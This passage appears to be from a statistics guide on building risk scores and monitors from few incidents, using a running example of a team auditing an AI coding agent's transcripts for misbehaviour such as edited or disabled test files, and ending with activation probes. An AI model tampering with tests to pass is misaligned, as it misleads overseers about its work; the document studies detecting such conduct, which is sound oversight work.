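Here $n$ is the number of cases needed, $p$ is again the number of candidate parameters, $S$ is the target shrinkage factor (normally 0.9), and $R^2$ is the Cox-Snell value the researcher expects in new data.

The base rate enters through $R^2$, whose maximum is well below 1 for rare events. If $\phi$ is the base rate,

$$R^2_{\max}=1-\left[\phi^{\phi}(1-\phi)^{1-\phi}\right]^2$$

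For a base rate of 1%, the maximum is 0.106. If researchers have no earlier model to go by, Riley and colleagues suggest assuming 15% of the maximum, which for the coding team is 0.0159. Each parameter then needs

$$\frac{1}{(0.9-1)\,\ln(1-0.0159/0.9)}\approx561\text{ transcripts}$$

The team's 1,200 transcripts and 12 events can therefore support a model with two parameters. A model with ten parameters would need about 5,600 transcripts and 56 events. At 1,200 transcripts a month, collecting them would take nearly five months, and the developer might well have replaced the agent by then.

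If the team fits all ten coefficients anyway, solving the same formula for $S$ gives 0.66, so the coefficients would be, on average, about 1.5 times as large as they should be.

When there is too little data, Riley and colleagues advise cutting the number of candidate parameters instead of accepting a lower $S$ or assuming a higher $R^2$. The team should use outside evidence, such as results from earlier agents, to choose its two parameters. It could also combine several signs into one score, as long as it sets the weights without looking at which transcripts contained misbehaviour.

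### A margin of error that fits the base rate

The criterion for overall risk needs more care. For a margin of error $\delta$, the required sample is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2\phi(1-\phi)$$

Riley and colleagues generally recommend a margin of error ($\delta$) of 0.05, or five percentage points. This is sensible for a disease that affects half of patients, where it requires 385 people. At a base rate of 1%, it requires only 16 transcripts, and there is an 85% chance that none of them would contain misbehaviour. The interval around a true rate of 1% would run from −4% to 6%.

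A margin of 0.005 is more useful. It requires 1,522 transcripts, with about 15 events, and gives an interval from 0.5% to 1.5%. The team's audit falls slightly short of this. A margin of 0.001 would require about 38,000 transcripts.

The guide by Riley and colleagues adds a criterion with the same weakness. The criterion limits the average error in the predicted risks, for example to 0.05. At a base rate of 1%, a model that gave every transcript a risk of zero would meet that limit, because its average error would be only 0.01.

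### How much the warning signs explain

The answer depends heavily on the assumed $R^2$. These are the requirements at a base rate of 1%:

| $R^2$ as a share of its maximum | Transcripts per parameter | Events per parameter | Events for ten parameters | Parameters that 1,200 transcripts support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,694 | 17 | 169 | 0 |
| 10% | 844 | 8.4 | 84 | 1 |
| 15% | 561 | 5.6 | 56 | 2 |
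| 30% | 278 | 2.8 | 28 | 4 |
| 50% | 183 | 1.8 | 18 | 6 |

In the last row, the criterion for apparent fit is slightly stricter than the one for shrinkage, so the figures come from that.

Weak warning signs need more data than strong ones because luck makes up a larger share of what they appear to explain, so no single number of events per parameter is right for every model. In medical examples, Riley and colleagues calculate a minimum of 4.8 events per parameter for diagnosing Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, and 23 for predicting whether a blood clot will recur.

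They suggest 50% of the maximum only when a predictor measures the outcome or its mechanism almost directly, as when current smoking predicts smoking a year later. An automated monitor that reads the whole transcript and looks for disabled tests might qualify, but session length would not. The team could look for evidence in a similar monitor's results on an earlier agent, but not in its own 12 events, because those would make the monitor look better than it is.

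A model with a low $R^2$ can still be useful. Riley and colleagues mention a model that predicts blood clots after childbirth, which affect 7.2 women per 10,000 deliveries. Its $R^2$ was 0.001, but its AUC was 0.70.

The number of cases needed also depends on how common the event is. Suppose half the attempts in a red-team dataset succeed, so the maximum $R^2$ is 0.75. A model whose $R^2$ is 15% of that maximum needs 75 attempts per parameter, 37 of them successful. That is nearly seven times as many events per parameter as in the coding team's audit, because the same 15% represents a weaker signal per event when the event happens in half of cases than when it happens in one in 100.

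### Hidden parameters

The $p$ in the formula counts every parameter the team considers, including those it later drops. If the team tries 100 warning signs and keeps the best one, $p$ is 100, even though the final model contains only one sign.

Suppose a developer has five incidents and 100 worthless signs, each of which appears in 20% of transcripts whether or not anything goes wrong. The chance that a given sign appears in at least four of the five incidents is

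$$5(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5=0.0067$$

Taken alone, such a match looks like strong evidence. The sign would seem to multiply the odds of an incident by 16 or more. But if the signs are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 will match this well is

$$1-(1-0.0067)^{100}=49\%$$

Signs that occur more often produce even better matches. If each sign appears in half of all transcripts, about three of the 100 will be present in all five incidents by luck, and another three will be absent from all five. Any of these six would give a separated dataset.

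If the base rate is 1% and $R^2$ is 15% of its maximum, considering 100 parameters requires about 56,000 transcripts containing 561 events. That is about 5.6 events per parameter, so five events are too few for even one.

Much of this searching never appears in the final write-up. An investigator may read the five incident reports, notice that all the sessions ran late at night, and propose the time of day as a warning sign. Someone else may try ten cut-offs for session length, or rewrite the monitor's instructions until the monitor catches all five incidents. Because the cut-offs overlap, trying ten of them adds less risk of overfitting than fitting ten separate parameters, but more than fitting one. A developer who wants others to trust a risk score should therefore record everything it tried.

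Selecting predictors automatically doesn't solve the overfitting problem. A common method, backward elimination, starts with all the predictors and repeatedly removes the one with the weakest statistical evidence. In simulations by van Smeden and colleagues, this generally made predictions worse than keeping every predictor, even when half of them were pure noise. Predictions were still somewhat worse at 50 events per parameter. With a small sample, the method can easily drop a useful warning sign and keep one that matched the incidents by chance, and it may select a different set from another sample.

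### The same transcript with a different risk

Even if the team uses only one sign and chooses it in advance, the risk it assigns to a transcript depends on which events are in its sample. Suppose half of all misbehaviour occurs in transcripts with an edited test file, and the agent doesn't change from month to month. In about one month in seven, 12 events would still split nine to three or more unevenly between transcripts with and without an edited test file. If nine were in transcripts with an edited test file, the team would estimate an odds ratio of 15 and a risk of 4.4% for those transcripts. If only three were, it would estimate an odds ratio of 1.7 and a risk of 1.5%.

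Statisticians call this instability, and it can be severe in models with more predictors. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, used data on 40,830 heart-attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. They built a model with eight predictors from the full data and another from a random 500 patients, 35 of whom had died. To see how much each model depended on its sample, they used bootstrapping:

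1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the original data, allowing repeats.
2. Build a new model from it, repeating every step of the original procedure, including any selection of predictors.
3. Use the new model to predict the risk of each original patient.
4. Repeat this at least 200 times and compare each patient's predictions.

With the full data, a patient whose original predicted risk was 20% got predictions between 15% and 25% from the other models. With 500 patients, the range was about 0% to 80%. Some patients with the same original prediction had a 15–20% chance of falling below a 10% treatment threshold under another model. Predictions varied this much even though the 500-patient sample had nearly three times as many events as the coding team has, and the models used a form of penalised regression, which builds shrinkage into the fit.

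The AUC did not reveal the problem. It was 0.82 for the small model, slightly better than the 0.80 for the full one, and between 0.77 and 0.82 for 95% of the refitted small models. The AUC averages over all pairs of patients, so it can stay stable while individual predicted risks change a lot. A developer who reports only a stable AUC has not shown that the score for any particular transcript is reliable.

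Larger samples reduce the problem. In the simulation with ten noise predictors, which Riley and colleagues took from earlier work by Riley and Collins, the range of estimated risks for a single person narrowed as the sample grew from 50 to 5,000 people.

### Sample sizes for individual predictions

The 2019 criteria are therefore only a minimum. They control overfitting on average, but they don't guarantee a precise risk for each case. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, give a formula for the uncertainty of an individual prediction from a logistic regression:

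$$\operatorname{var}\left(\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\right)=\frac{x\,I^{-1}x^{\top}}{n}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the predicted risk for a case, $x$ is that case's row of predictor values (with a 1 in front for the intercept), and $I$ is the average information each case gives about the coefficients. Halving the uncertainty on the log-odds scale takes four times as many cases. Predictions are usually least certain for cases with rare combinations of predictor values.

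One example is a model with three yes-or-no predictors of foot ulcers in people with diabetes. The base rate is 5.9%, and the earlier criteria require 453 people, including 27 with ulcers. At that size, the 95% interval for people with the rarest combination of predictors would run from 28% to 70%, around a true risk of 49%. A study would need 9,126 people to narrow every interval to ten percentage points or less.

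Whether such precision is worthwhile depends on the decision. If doctors offer preventive treatment above a risk of 6%, they would offer it at any risk in an interval from 28% to 70%, and Riley and colleagues consider 453 people adequate. For a threshold of 20%, they suggest about 1,224 people.

The same reasoning applies to the coding team's one-sign model, which predicts a 3.0% risk for a transcript with an edited test file, with an interval of about 1.4% to 6.5%. If a person reviews every transcript above 10%, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision, because the whole interval is below that threshold. With a threshold of 2%, the team can't be confident that the risk for these transcripts is high enough to require review.

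### Sample sizes for machine learning

These formulas are for regression, but many AI monitors use more flexible methods. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formulas with a simulation that works for any method that learns from labelled examples. The researcher specifies a plausible true model and uses it to generate a large artificial population, then draws a training sample of the planned size, builds a model from it with the planned method, and tests that model on the population. Repeating the sampling, building and testing about 1,000 times shows how well the method does on average and how often it fails badly.

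The coding team could run such a simulation before auditing anything. It can compute its warning signs for every transcript and measure how often they occur together. It would still have to assume how strongly each sign predicts misbehaviour, and should try several assumptions.

Riley and colleagues illustrate the framework with complications of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy. The model has ten parameters, and the true model has an AUC of 0.76. They judge calibration partly by its slope, which is 1 for an ideal model and below 1 when predictions are too extreme. These are some of the average results:

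| Method | Slope, 75 patients | Slope, 456 patients | AUC, 75 patients | AUC, 456 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.97 | 1.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gradient boosting, deep trees | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

A random forest averages many decision trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. With deep trees, both methods were still badly overfitted at 456 patients, the minimum that the 2019 criteria give for logistic regression. The shallow forest had a nearly perfect average slope with 75 patients, but with more data its predictions became not extreme enough, so the good result in the small sample probably came from two opposite errors cancelling out.

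Complications affected 68% of patients in this population, so the smaller group in a sample of 75 is the 24 patients without complications. That gives 2.4 patients per parameter, still twice the coding team's 1.2. The 2019 formula predicts a slope of about 0.61 for ordinary logistic regression with 75 patients, but the simulated average was 0.45. The formula seems to overestimate the slope when data are this scarce, so the coding team's figure of 0.66 is probably too high as well.

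Even when the average calibration slope is acceptable, the slope of an individual model can be far from it. With 456 patients, logistic regression had only a 36% chance of producing a slope between 0.9 and 1.1. One form of penalised regression needed about 1,000 patients for a 90% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. Using the same penalised method with 75 patients, Riley and colleagues found that adding ten noise predictors reduced the chance of keeping at least 90% of the true model's clinical benefit from around 70% to 14%.

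More flexible methods generally need more events because they estimate many more parameters from the same inputs, for example by testing combinations of predictors. Riley and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that machine learning can need more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression, and that some methods remain unstable even with more than 200 events per predictor. With 12 incidents and ten warning signs, switching from regression to a more flexible method would probably make the overfitting worse.

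## Penalised regression and its limits

With 12 events and ten warning signs, ordinary regression would give the coding team coefficients about 1.5 times too large. The safest remedy is to use fewer signs. Another is shrinkage, which pulls the coefficients towards zero, either after the fit or, in penalised regression, during it. Shrinkage usually improves predictions on average, but the team has only one dataset, with too few events to estimate reliably how much shrinkage it needs.

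### What each method does to the coefficients

Ordinary logistic regression picks the coefficients that maximise the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes the observed outcomes:

$$\ell(\beta)=\sum_i\left[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event, and $p_i$ is the predicted risk.

Uniform shrinkage does not change this step, but afterwards multiplies every coefficient by the same factor $S$. The team can calculate $S$ as $1-p/LR$ or estimate it by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model on resampled data, testing each refitted model on the original transcripts and averaging the calibration slopes. With an $S$ of 0.66, the odds ratio for an edited test file would fall from 5.1 to 2.9. The team must then refit the intercept so that the predicted risks still add up to 12 events. If this were the only sign in the model,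 the predicted risk would fall from 3.0% to 2.2% for transcripts with an edited test file and rise from 0.6% to 0.8% for the others.

Ridge, lasso and elastic net subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood instead:

$$\text{ridge: }\ \ell(\beta)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2\qquad\text{lasso: }\ \ell(\beta)-\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

$$\text{elastic net: }\ \ell(\beta)-\lambda_1\sum_j|\beta_j|-\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

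The tuning parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a value of zero gives ordinary regression. The penalty does not apply to the intercept, so the predicted total number of incidents still matches the observed total. Software usually puts all the predictors on a common scale first, because otherwise measuring session length in hours instead of minutes would change the result.

Suppose two unrelated signs have ordinary coefficients of 1.63 and 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.58 (variance $v = 0.34$). Because the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic near its peak, ridge turns a coefficient $b$ into roughly $b/(1+\lambda v)$, while lasso turns a positive $b$ into roughly $b-\lambda v$, or zero if that is negative.

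| Method | Strong sign | Weak sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1.63 | 0.40 |
| Uniform shrinkage, $S=0.66$ | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| Ridge, $\lambda=2$ | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Lasso, $\lambda=2$ | 0.95 | 0 |
| Elastic net, $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$ | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Lasso drops weak predictors from the model, whereas ridge keeps them all. In the simulations in *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2015), ridge performed well unless many predictors were noise. Lasso performed better than ridge with noise but worse with correlated predictors, since it may keep one of a correlated group more or less at random. Elastic net performed well in every scenario.

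These penalties can be interpreted as Bayesian priors. Ridge gives the most probable coefficients under a normal prior centred on zero with variance $1/\lambda$, and lasso gives the most probable coefficients under a prior with a sharp peak at zero. A ridge penalty with $\lambda=2$ corresponds to a 95% prior probability that each odds ratio lies between 1/4 and 4.

### A sign that every incident carries

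Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts with four incidents. All four carry a certain warning sign, and so do 96 of the 996 non-incidents.

| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 4 | 96 |
| Sign absent | 0 | 900 |

The ordinary odds ratio is $(4\times900)/(96\times0)$, which is infinite. Statisticians call this quasi-complete separation, because no incident in these data occurred without the sign, but the sign also appeared 96 times without an incident. As van Smeden and colleagues explain, a combination of signs can also separate the data when no single sign does.

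The sign is probably useful. If it had no predictive value and the developer had chosen it in advance, the chance of all four incidents having it would be only about 1 in 10,000. But four incidents are too few to show how strong the sign is, and they don't justify concluding that a transcript without it has exactly zero risk.

Firth's correction gives a finite answer. It maximises

$$\ell(\beta)+\tfrac12\ln|I(\beta)|$$

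where $I(\beta)$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the data say about the coefficients. The added term is largest when predicted risks are near 50%, so it pulls them in that direction. It has no tuning parameter. With one yes-or-no sign, Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, note that it is the same as adding half a case to each cell of the table. The odds ratio becomes

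$$\frac{4.5\times900.5}{96.5\times0.5}\approx84$$

The standard error of the log odds ratio is $\sqrt{1/4.5+1/96.5+1/0.5+1/900.5}=1.49$, which gives a 95% Wald interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors on the log scale) of about 4.5 to 1,570. Most of the uncertainty comes from the half-incident added to the empty cell. Puhr and colleagues prefer profile likelihood intervals, which follow the actual shape of the penalised likelihood. Here that interval runs from about 9 to 11,000, so the data give a reasonable lower limit for the odds ratio but hardly any upper limit.

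A developer could also keep collecting transcripts until an incident without the sign turns up. *Bring More Data!* tested this strategy in simulations and found it adequate but inefficient compared with applying Firth's correction to the original data.

### Correcting the predicted total

Firth's correction has the side effect of raising the average predicted risk when events are rare. With the correction, the predicted risks are $4.5/101$, or 4.46%, for transcripts with the sign and $0.5/901$, or 0.055%, for those without it. Over the 1,000 transcripts, these add up to about 4.95 incidents, when there were four. The excess comes from the added half-cases, because half of them are incidents, compared with 0.4% of the real transcripts.

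In general, Firth's correction adds about $(p+1)/2$ artificial events, where $p$ is the number of predictors. For the coding team's ten signs, it would add 5.5 events to the 12 real ones, making the average predicted risk about 45% too high. Puhr and colleagues show that an adjustment King and Zeng recommended for predictions exactly doubles this excess, which would bring the predicted total in the four-incident example to 5.9.

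Puhr and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, FLIC (Firth-type logistic regression with intercept correction), refits the intercept so that the predicted total equals the observed total and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. In the example, the intercept falls from $-7.50$ to $-7.72$ and the odds ratio stays at 84.

The second, FLAC (Firth-type logistic regression with added covariate), works on the artificial data directly:

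1. Fit the model with Firth's correction and find each case's weight $h_i$, which reflects its influence on the fit.
2. Add two copies of each case to the dataset, one with its real outcome and one with the opposite outcome, each with weight $h_i/2$.
3. Add a variable that is 0 for the real cases and 1 for the copies.
4. Fit an ordinary logistic regression to everything, including the new variable.

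The copies still stabilise the coefficients, but the new variable accounts for their high event rate, so they no longer inflate the predicted risks for real cases.

FLIC and FLAC agree almost perfectly in this example, but they can differ. Puhr and colleagues give a case with five events among 100 people without a risk factor and one event among five people with it. For people with the risk factor, ordinary regression predicts a risk of 20%, Firth's correction 25%, FLIC 22.8% and FLAC 16.8%.

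A prior can also make the estimated odds ratio finite. The log-F prior in the next table is very weak, with a 95% range for the odds ratio of roughly 1/650 to 650. The two normal priors are ridge penalties with $\lambda$ fixed in advance.

| Method | Odds ratio | Risk with sign | Risk without sign | Predicted incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | infinite | 4.0% | 0% | 4 |
| Firth's correction | 84 | 4.5% | 0.055% | 4.95 |
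| FLIC | 84 | 3.6% | 0.044% | 4 |
| FLAC | 84 | 3.6% | 0.045% | 4 |
| Log-F prior | 68 | 3.5% | 0.054% | 4 |
| Normal prior, 1/16 to 16 | 17 | 2.6% | 0.16% | 4 |
| Normal prior, 1/4 to 4 | 4.0 | 1.2% | 0.31% | 4 |

The estimated odds ratio depends mostly on the choice of method. The last prior shrinks the estimate too much for a sign chosen in advance, because if the true odds ratio were 4, the chance of all four incidents carrying the sign would be less than 1%. That prior would be more sensible if the developer had found the sign by searching through hundreds of candidates.

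### The case for penalties

Medical statisticians disagree about how much penalties help when events are few. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *How to develop a more accurate risk prediction model*, recommend trying them when there are fewer than ten events per parameter. Their example model predicts mechanical failure of artificial heart valves. It has ten coefficients, and only 56 of the 3,118 patients had a failure, or 5.6 events per parameter.

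Ordinary regression had a calibration slope of 0.76, below the ideal of 1, so its predictions were too extreme. Removing predictors by backward elimination raised the slope only to 0.77, while ridge had a slope of 1.01 and lasso 0.94. For one high-risk patient, a 20-year-old woman, the predicted risk fell from 18% to 12% with ridge and 15% with lasso. The AUC was about 0.80 for every method, so the penalties improved calibration but not the ranking of patients by risk.

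These slopes are averages over bootstrap samples. They don't show how far a penalty might miss in any one dataset.

### The case against relying on them

In *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance* (2020), Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues examined how shrinkage performs in individual datasets. They simulated 60 scenarios 1,000 times each, with 3 to 50 events per parameter, and tested every model on a very large population. Shrinkage brought the typical calibration slope closer to 1, but for most methods the slopes also varied more between datasets.

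In one of the harshest scenarios, each dataset had 30 people, 15 events and five unrelated predictors. The slope was typically off from its ideal value by a factor of about 3.5 with ordinary regression, about 9 with ridge, and 2.7 with Firth's correction and a refitted intercept. With ten events per parameter, all three factors were between 1.3 and 1.5. In most scenarios, though, shrinkage reduced this kind of error.

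They found that most methods tended to shrink least in the datasets that needed it most. The formula $S=1-p/LR$ shows why. For the coding team's ten signs, $LR$ would be about 29 on average. In a month when chance exaggerates the signs' effects, $LR$ might be 40, which gives an $S$ of 0.75. In a month when chance makes them look weaker, it might be 20, which gives 0.5. The first month needs more shrinkage but gets less, because chance matches raise $LR$ just as strong signs do.

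Uniform shrinkage would have worsened the calibration of one ovarian cancer model. The model's calibration slope was 1.09 in 312 other patients from the same study, so its predictions were slightly too cautious. Overfitting had seemed almost certain, because the developers considered 52 parameters with 191 cancers, or 3.7 events per parameter, and used the data to choose the predictors. Shrinkage would have multiplied the coefficients by 0.89 and raised the slope to 1.22. The test group had only 75 cancers, so chance may explain some of this result.

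Firth's correction was the exception in these simulations. It shrank coefficients only a little, but its results varied less than those of ordinary regression, and it tended to shrink more when more was needed. Van Calster and colleagues reject an earlier suggestion by Ambler and others that 2.5 events per parameter might be enough with ridge or lasso. For very small datasets, they advise finding more data, cutting the number of predictors in advance or not building a model.

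### Why the tuning parameter is hard to estimate

Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, repeat this for every part and keep the $\lambda$ with the smallest total error. With 12 events, the parts average about one event each, and more than a quarter of them have none.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, measured how uncertain the choice of $\lambda$ is. They simulated datasets of 100 to 1,000 people, half of whom had the event, with five real predictors and 15 noise predictors. For each of ten sample sizes, they generated 500 datasets, built models with six methods and tested them on 5,000 new people. In the smallest datasets, which had 2.5 events per parameter, the estimates of $\lambda$ varied widely,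 and some methods produced calibration slopes anywhere from about 0 to 5.

They also estimated the uniform shrinkage factor for a model that predicts blood pressure a year ahead from seven predictors:

| Patients | Estimated $S$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.94 | 0.77 to 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.43 to 1.21 |

In a blood pressure model fitted to 50 patients, the best estimate was that every coefficient should be reduced by 22%, but the data were also compatible with cutting them by more than half or increasing them by a fifth. Moving from one end of that range to the other changed the predictions for ten patients by more than 10 mmHg. Blood pressure is a continuous outcome, so every patient provides information. Riley and colleagues found that the uncertainty was greatest when predictors explain little of the variation in the outcome, and in models of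 rare events, predictors can explain only a little.

Even one case can change the answer completely. Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *To tune or not to tune*, compare two datasets of 100 cases:

| | Events with sign | Non-events with sign | Events without sign | Non-events without sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 9 | 71 | 0 | 20 |
| Dataset 2 | 9 | 71 | 1 | 19 |

Leave-one-out cross-validation set the ridge penalty, $\lambda$. In dataset 1, predicting zero risk for every case without the sign is always right, so shrinkage does almost nothing to reduce the cross-validation error. Cross-validation selected the smallest $\lambda$ tested, 0.000001, which leaves the separation problem unsolved. In dataset 2, leaving out the single event without the sign produces a model that gives this case a risk of zero. That error outweighs the errors on all the other cases, so cross-validation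 selected the largest $\lambda$ tested, 100, which gave a coefficient of 0.06, compared with 0.88 for ordinary regression. Firth's correction gave coefficients of 1.7 in dataset 1 and 0.55 in dataset 2, and a prior fixed in advance gave 1.54 and 0.65.

Across 72 larger simulated scenarios, Šinkovec and colleagues found that the tuned $\lambda$ mostly correlated negatively with the best $\lambda$. Fixing the penalty in advance gave more stable results, but tuned penalties often predicted better when the model included noise predictors. A fixed penalty therefore works best if the team has already removed predictors it has no good reason to include.

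### Better on average, unreliable in one dataset

The two sides are mostly measuring different things. One of Puhr and colleagues' simulations shows both results at once, with a base rate of 1%, 3,000 cases, about 30 events and ten fairly weak predictors:

| Method | Typical error in predicted risk | Average calibration slope | Standard deviation of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.84 points | 0.51 | 0.17 |
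| FLIC | 0.82 points | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| FLAC | 0.75 points | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Ridge | 0.60 points | 1.35 | 0.81 |

Ridge had by far the smallest error, measured in percentage points of risk, but also by far the least predictable calibration slope. Ordinary regression's predictions were nearly always too extreme, while ridge's could be nearly right, still too extreme or much too cautious. Someone building hundreds of models would be better off with ridge, but a team building only one can't tell which of these results it has without new data.

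The two sides now disagree less. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* (Martin, Riley and colleagues, 2021) found that penalties still reduced average overfitting in datasets that met the minimum sample size, though performance varied more. The paper recommends using penalties on such datasets and reporting the variability.

In *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024) trace part of the problem to cross-validation. Each training set in tenfold cross-validation is 10% smaller than the full dataset, so it needs more shrinkage, and the chosen $\lambda$ tends to be too large. They first resample the data into a slightly larger dataset, so that each training set is the size of the original, and repeat this about 100 times. This improved calibration substantially, but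 they tested sample sizes close to the recommended minimum, and the coding team's sample is far below that minimum for its ten-sign model. For separated data, they too suggest Firth's correction.

*Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (Pavlou, Omar and Ambler, 2025) proposes a measure that takes both concerns into account, the probability that a single dataset will produce an acceptable model, for example one with a calibration slope between 0.85 and 1.15. This probability can be low even at the recommended sample size, especially with few predictors, and shrinkage tends to raise it. That increase is a better argument for penalties than good average performance, because it concerns the one model that a team will use.

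With 12 events, the coding team has little reason to tune a penalty on ten signs. It would do better to choose two signs in advance and use FLIC, FLAC or a fixed prior. The choice of method matters less if auditors only need a ranking, because uniform shrinkage keeps transcripts in the same order as ordinary regression and the other methods usually change the AUC very little.

Penalties also make uncertainty harder to report. Puhr and colleagues analysed 440 heart operations, 16 of which led to complications at the site where surgeons had connected the patient to a heart-lung machine. Ordinary regression gave an odds ratio of 5.7 for the older of two techniques, with an interval of 1.9 to 17, while ridge gave 3.1, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.6. The ridge interval is narrower, but it doesn't account for the bias that ridge introduces on purpose or for the uncertainty in $\lambda$. Puhr and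 colleagues recommend ridge for those who need only predictions, and FLAC or a weak prior for those who also need valid intervals.

### Priors from earlier models

Ridge and lasso shrink every coefficient towards zero without using any prior knowledge of its sign. A developer often has some of this knowledge from monitoring earlier agents. Martin and colleagues point out that a Bayesian model can include it, whether it comes from an existing model or from experts.

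Suppose a larger audit of an earlier agent found an odds ratio of 4 for edited test files, with a 95% interval of 2 to 8. The coding team's own data give 5.1, with an interval of 1.6 to 16. On the log scale, the team can average the two estimates, weighting each by one over its variance:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\beta_{\text{old}}/v_{\text{old}}+\beta_{\text{new}}/v_{\text{new}}}{1/v_{\text{old}}+1/v_{\text{new}}}$$

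The old estimate has a variance of 0.125 and the new one has a variance of 0.34. Combining them gives an odds ratio of 4.3, with an interval of 2.4 to 7.7. A normal prior centred on no effect, with a range of 1/4 to 4, would instead have reduced the estimate to about 2.6.

The gain depends on the new agent behaving like the old one. If the developer has since trained the agent not to touch test files, the old odds ratio may be badly wrong. The team can allow for this by widening the prior. Doubling its standard deviation gives a prior range of 1 to 16 and a combined estimate of 4.6, with an interval of 1.9 to 11, which is still more precise than the new data alone. The team should choose the width before looking at the new results, or it will be tempted to pick the prior that gives the answer it expected.

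The intercept needs separate treatment because a new agent may misbehave half as often as the old one even when the same signs predict its misbehaviour. In that case, a prior on the coefficients can carry over, but the intercept should come mainly from new, representative data.

### Why oversampling makes the risks wrong

Machine-learning engineers often respond to rare events by balancing the classes before training. Random oversampling duplicates events until they are as common as non-events, while random undersampling discards non-events. SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique, creates artificial events by picking points between similar real ones.

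If the coding team duplicated its 12 events until there were 1,188, it would multiply the predicted odds of misbehaviour by 99. The predicted risk would rise from 3.0% to 75% for a transcript with an edited test file, and from 0.6% to 37% for other transcripts. The odds ratio would still be 5.1, but its interval would shrink from 1.6–16 to about 4.2–6.2, because the software would treat 99 copies of one event as 99 independent events. Undersampling to only 12 clean transcripts, to match the 12 events, would instead widen the interval, typically to about 0.8–34.

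In simulations with a base rate of 1%, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) found that all three methods raised the typical log odds by at least 4.5, close to the $\ln 99=4.6$ implied by the coding team's example. None of the methods consistently improved the AUC, and undersampling often lowered it. SMOTE and oversampling also made the predictions too extreme, even with a ridge penalty.

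Balancing the classes seems to help because many people classify a case as an event only if its predicted risk exceeds 50%. At a base rate of 1%, an ordinary model almost never predicts a risk that high, so it misses nearly every event. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues got a similar balance between missed events and false alarms by lowering the threshold instead. The coding team could review every transcript with a predicted risk above 2%, without balancing its data.

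Real datasets give the same result. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, using regression, decision-tree methods and neural networks. Balancing lowered the AUC by between 0.002 and 0.01 on average and generally worsened calibration.

In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, refitting the intercept on the original data corrected the average predicted risk, much as King and Zeng's formula does for a deliberately enriched sample. Refitting can't restore the information that undersampling discards, and it may not be enough for more flexible models. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites simulations of machine-learning models in which recalibration didn't always correct the miscalibration. None of the 71 empirical studies in that review reported a calibration measure, so miscalibration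 could easily have gone unnoticed.

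## Detectors trained on a handful of confirmed cases

Researchers have trained activation probes, which are AI monitors with thousands of inputs, on fewer than ten confirmed cases and found that they ranked new cases well. The guidance on events per parameter suggests that these probes should be useless. By that guidance, the coding team's 12 events can support a model with about two parameters.

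### What an activation probe reads

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to work out the next token. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its inputs. The most common kind, a linear probe, often averages the activations over a whole reply and then calculates a score:

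$$s=b+\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_ja_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the average of the $j$-th activation, $w_j$ is its weight, and $b$ is the intercept. Logistic regression usually sets the weights, so $s$ is the log odds and each weight is a predictor parameter.

The open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B has 5,120 activations per token at each layer. A linear probe trained on one layer with ten confirmed examples of the behaviour would have 0.002 events per parameter. The rule of ten would require more than 51,000 examples.

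Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model already calculates. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes probes trained on synthetic data to recognise conversations in which serious harm was at stake. On varied real data, they did about as well as medium-sized language models, with about a millionth of the computation.

### Why a few examples can be enough

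Suppose the coding team trains a linear probe with 5,120 inputs on its 1,200 transcripts. Because there are fewer transcripts than inputs, the probe can almost certainly separate the 12 misbehaving transcripts from the rest perfectly. It could do the same for any 12 transcripts chosen at random, so a perfect score on the training data is not evidence that the probe detects misbehavior. This is the same separation problem as before, and a penalty only picks one of the many sets of weights that fit the data.

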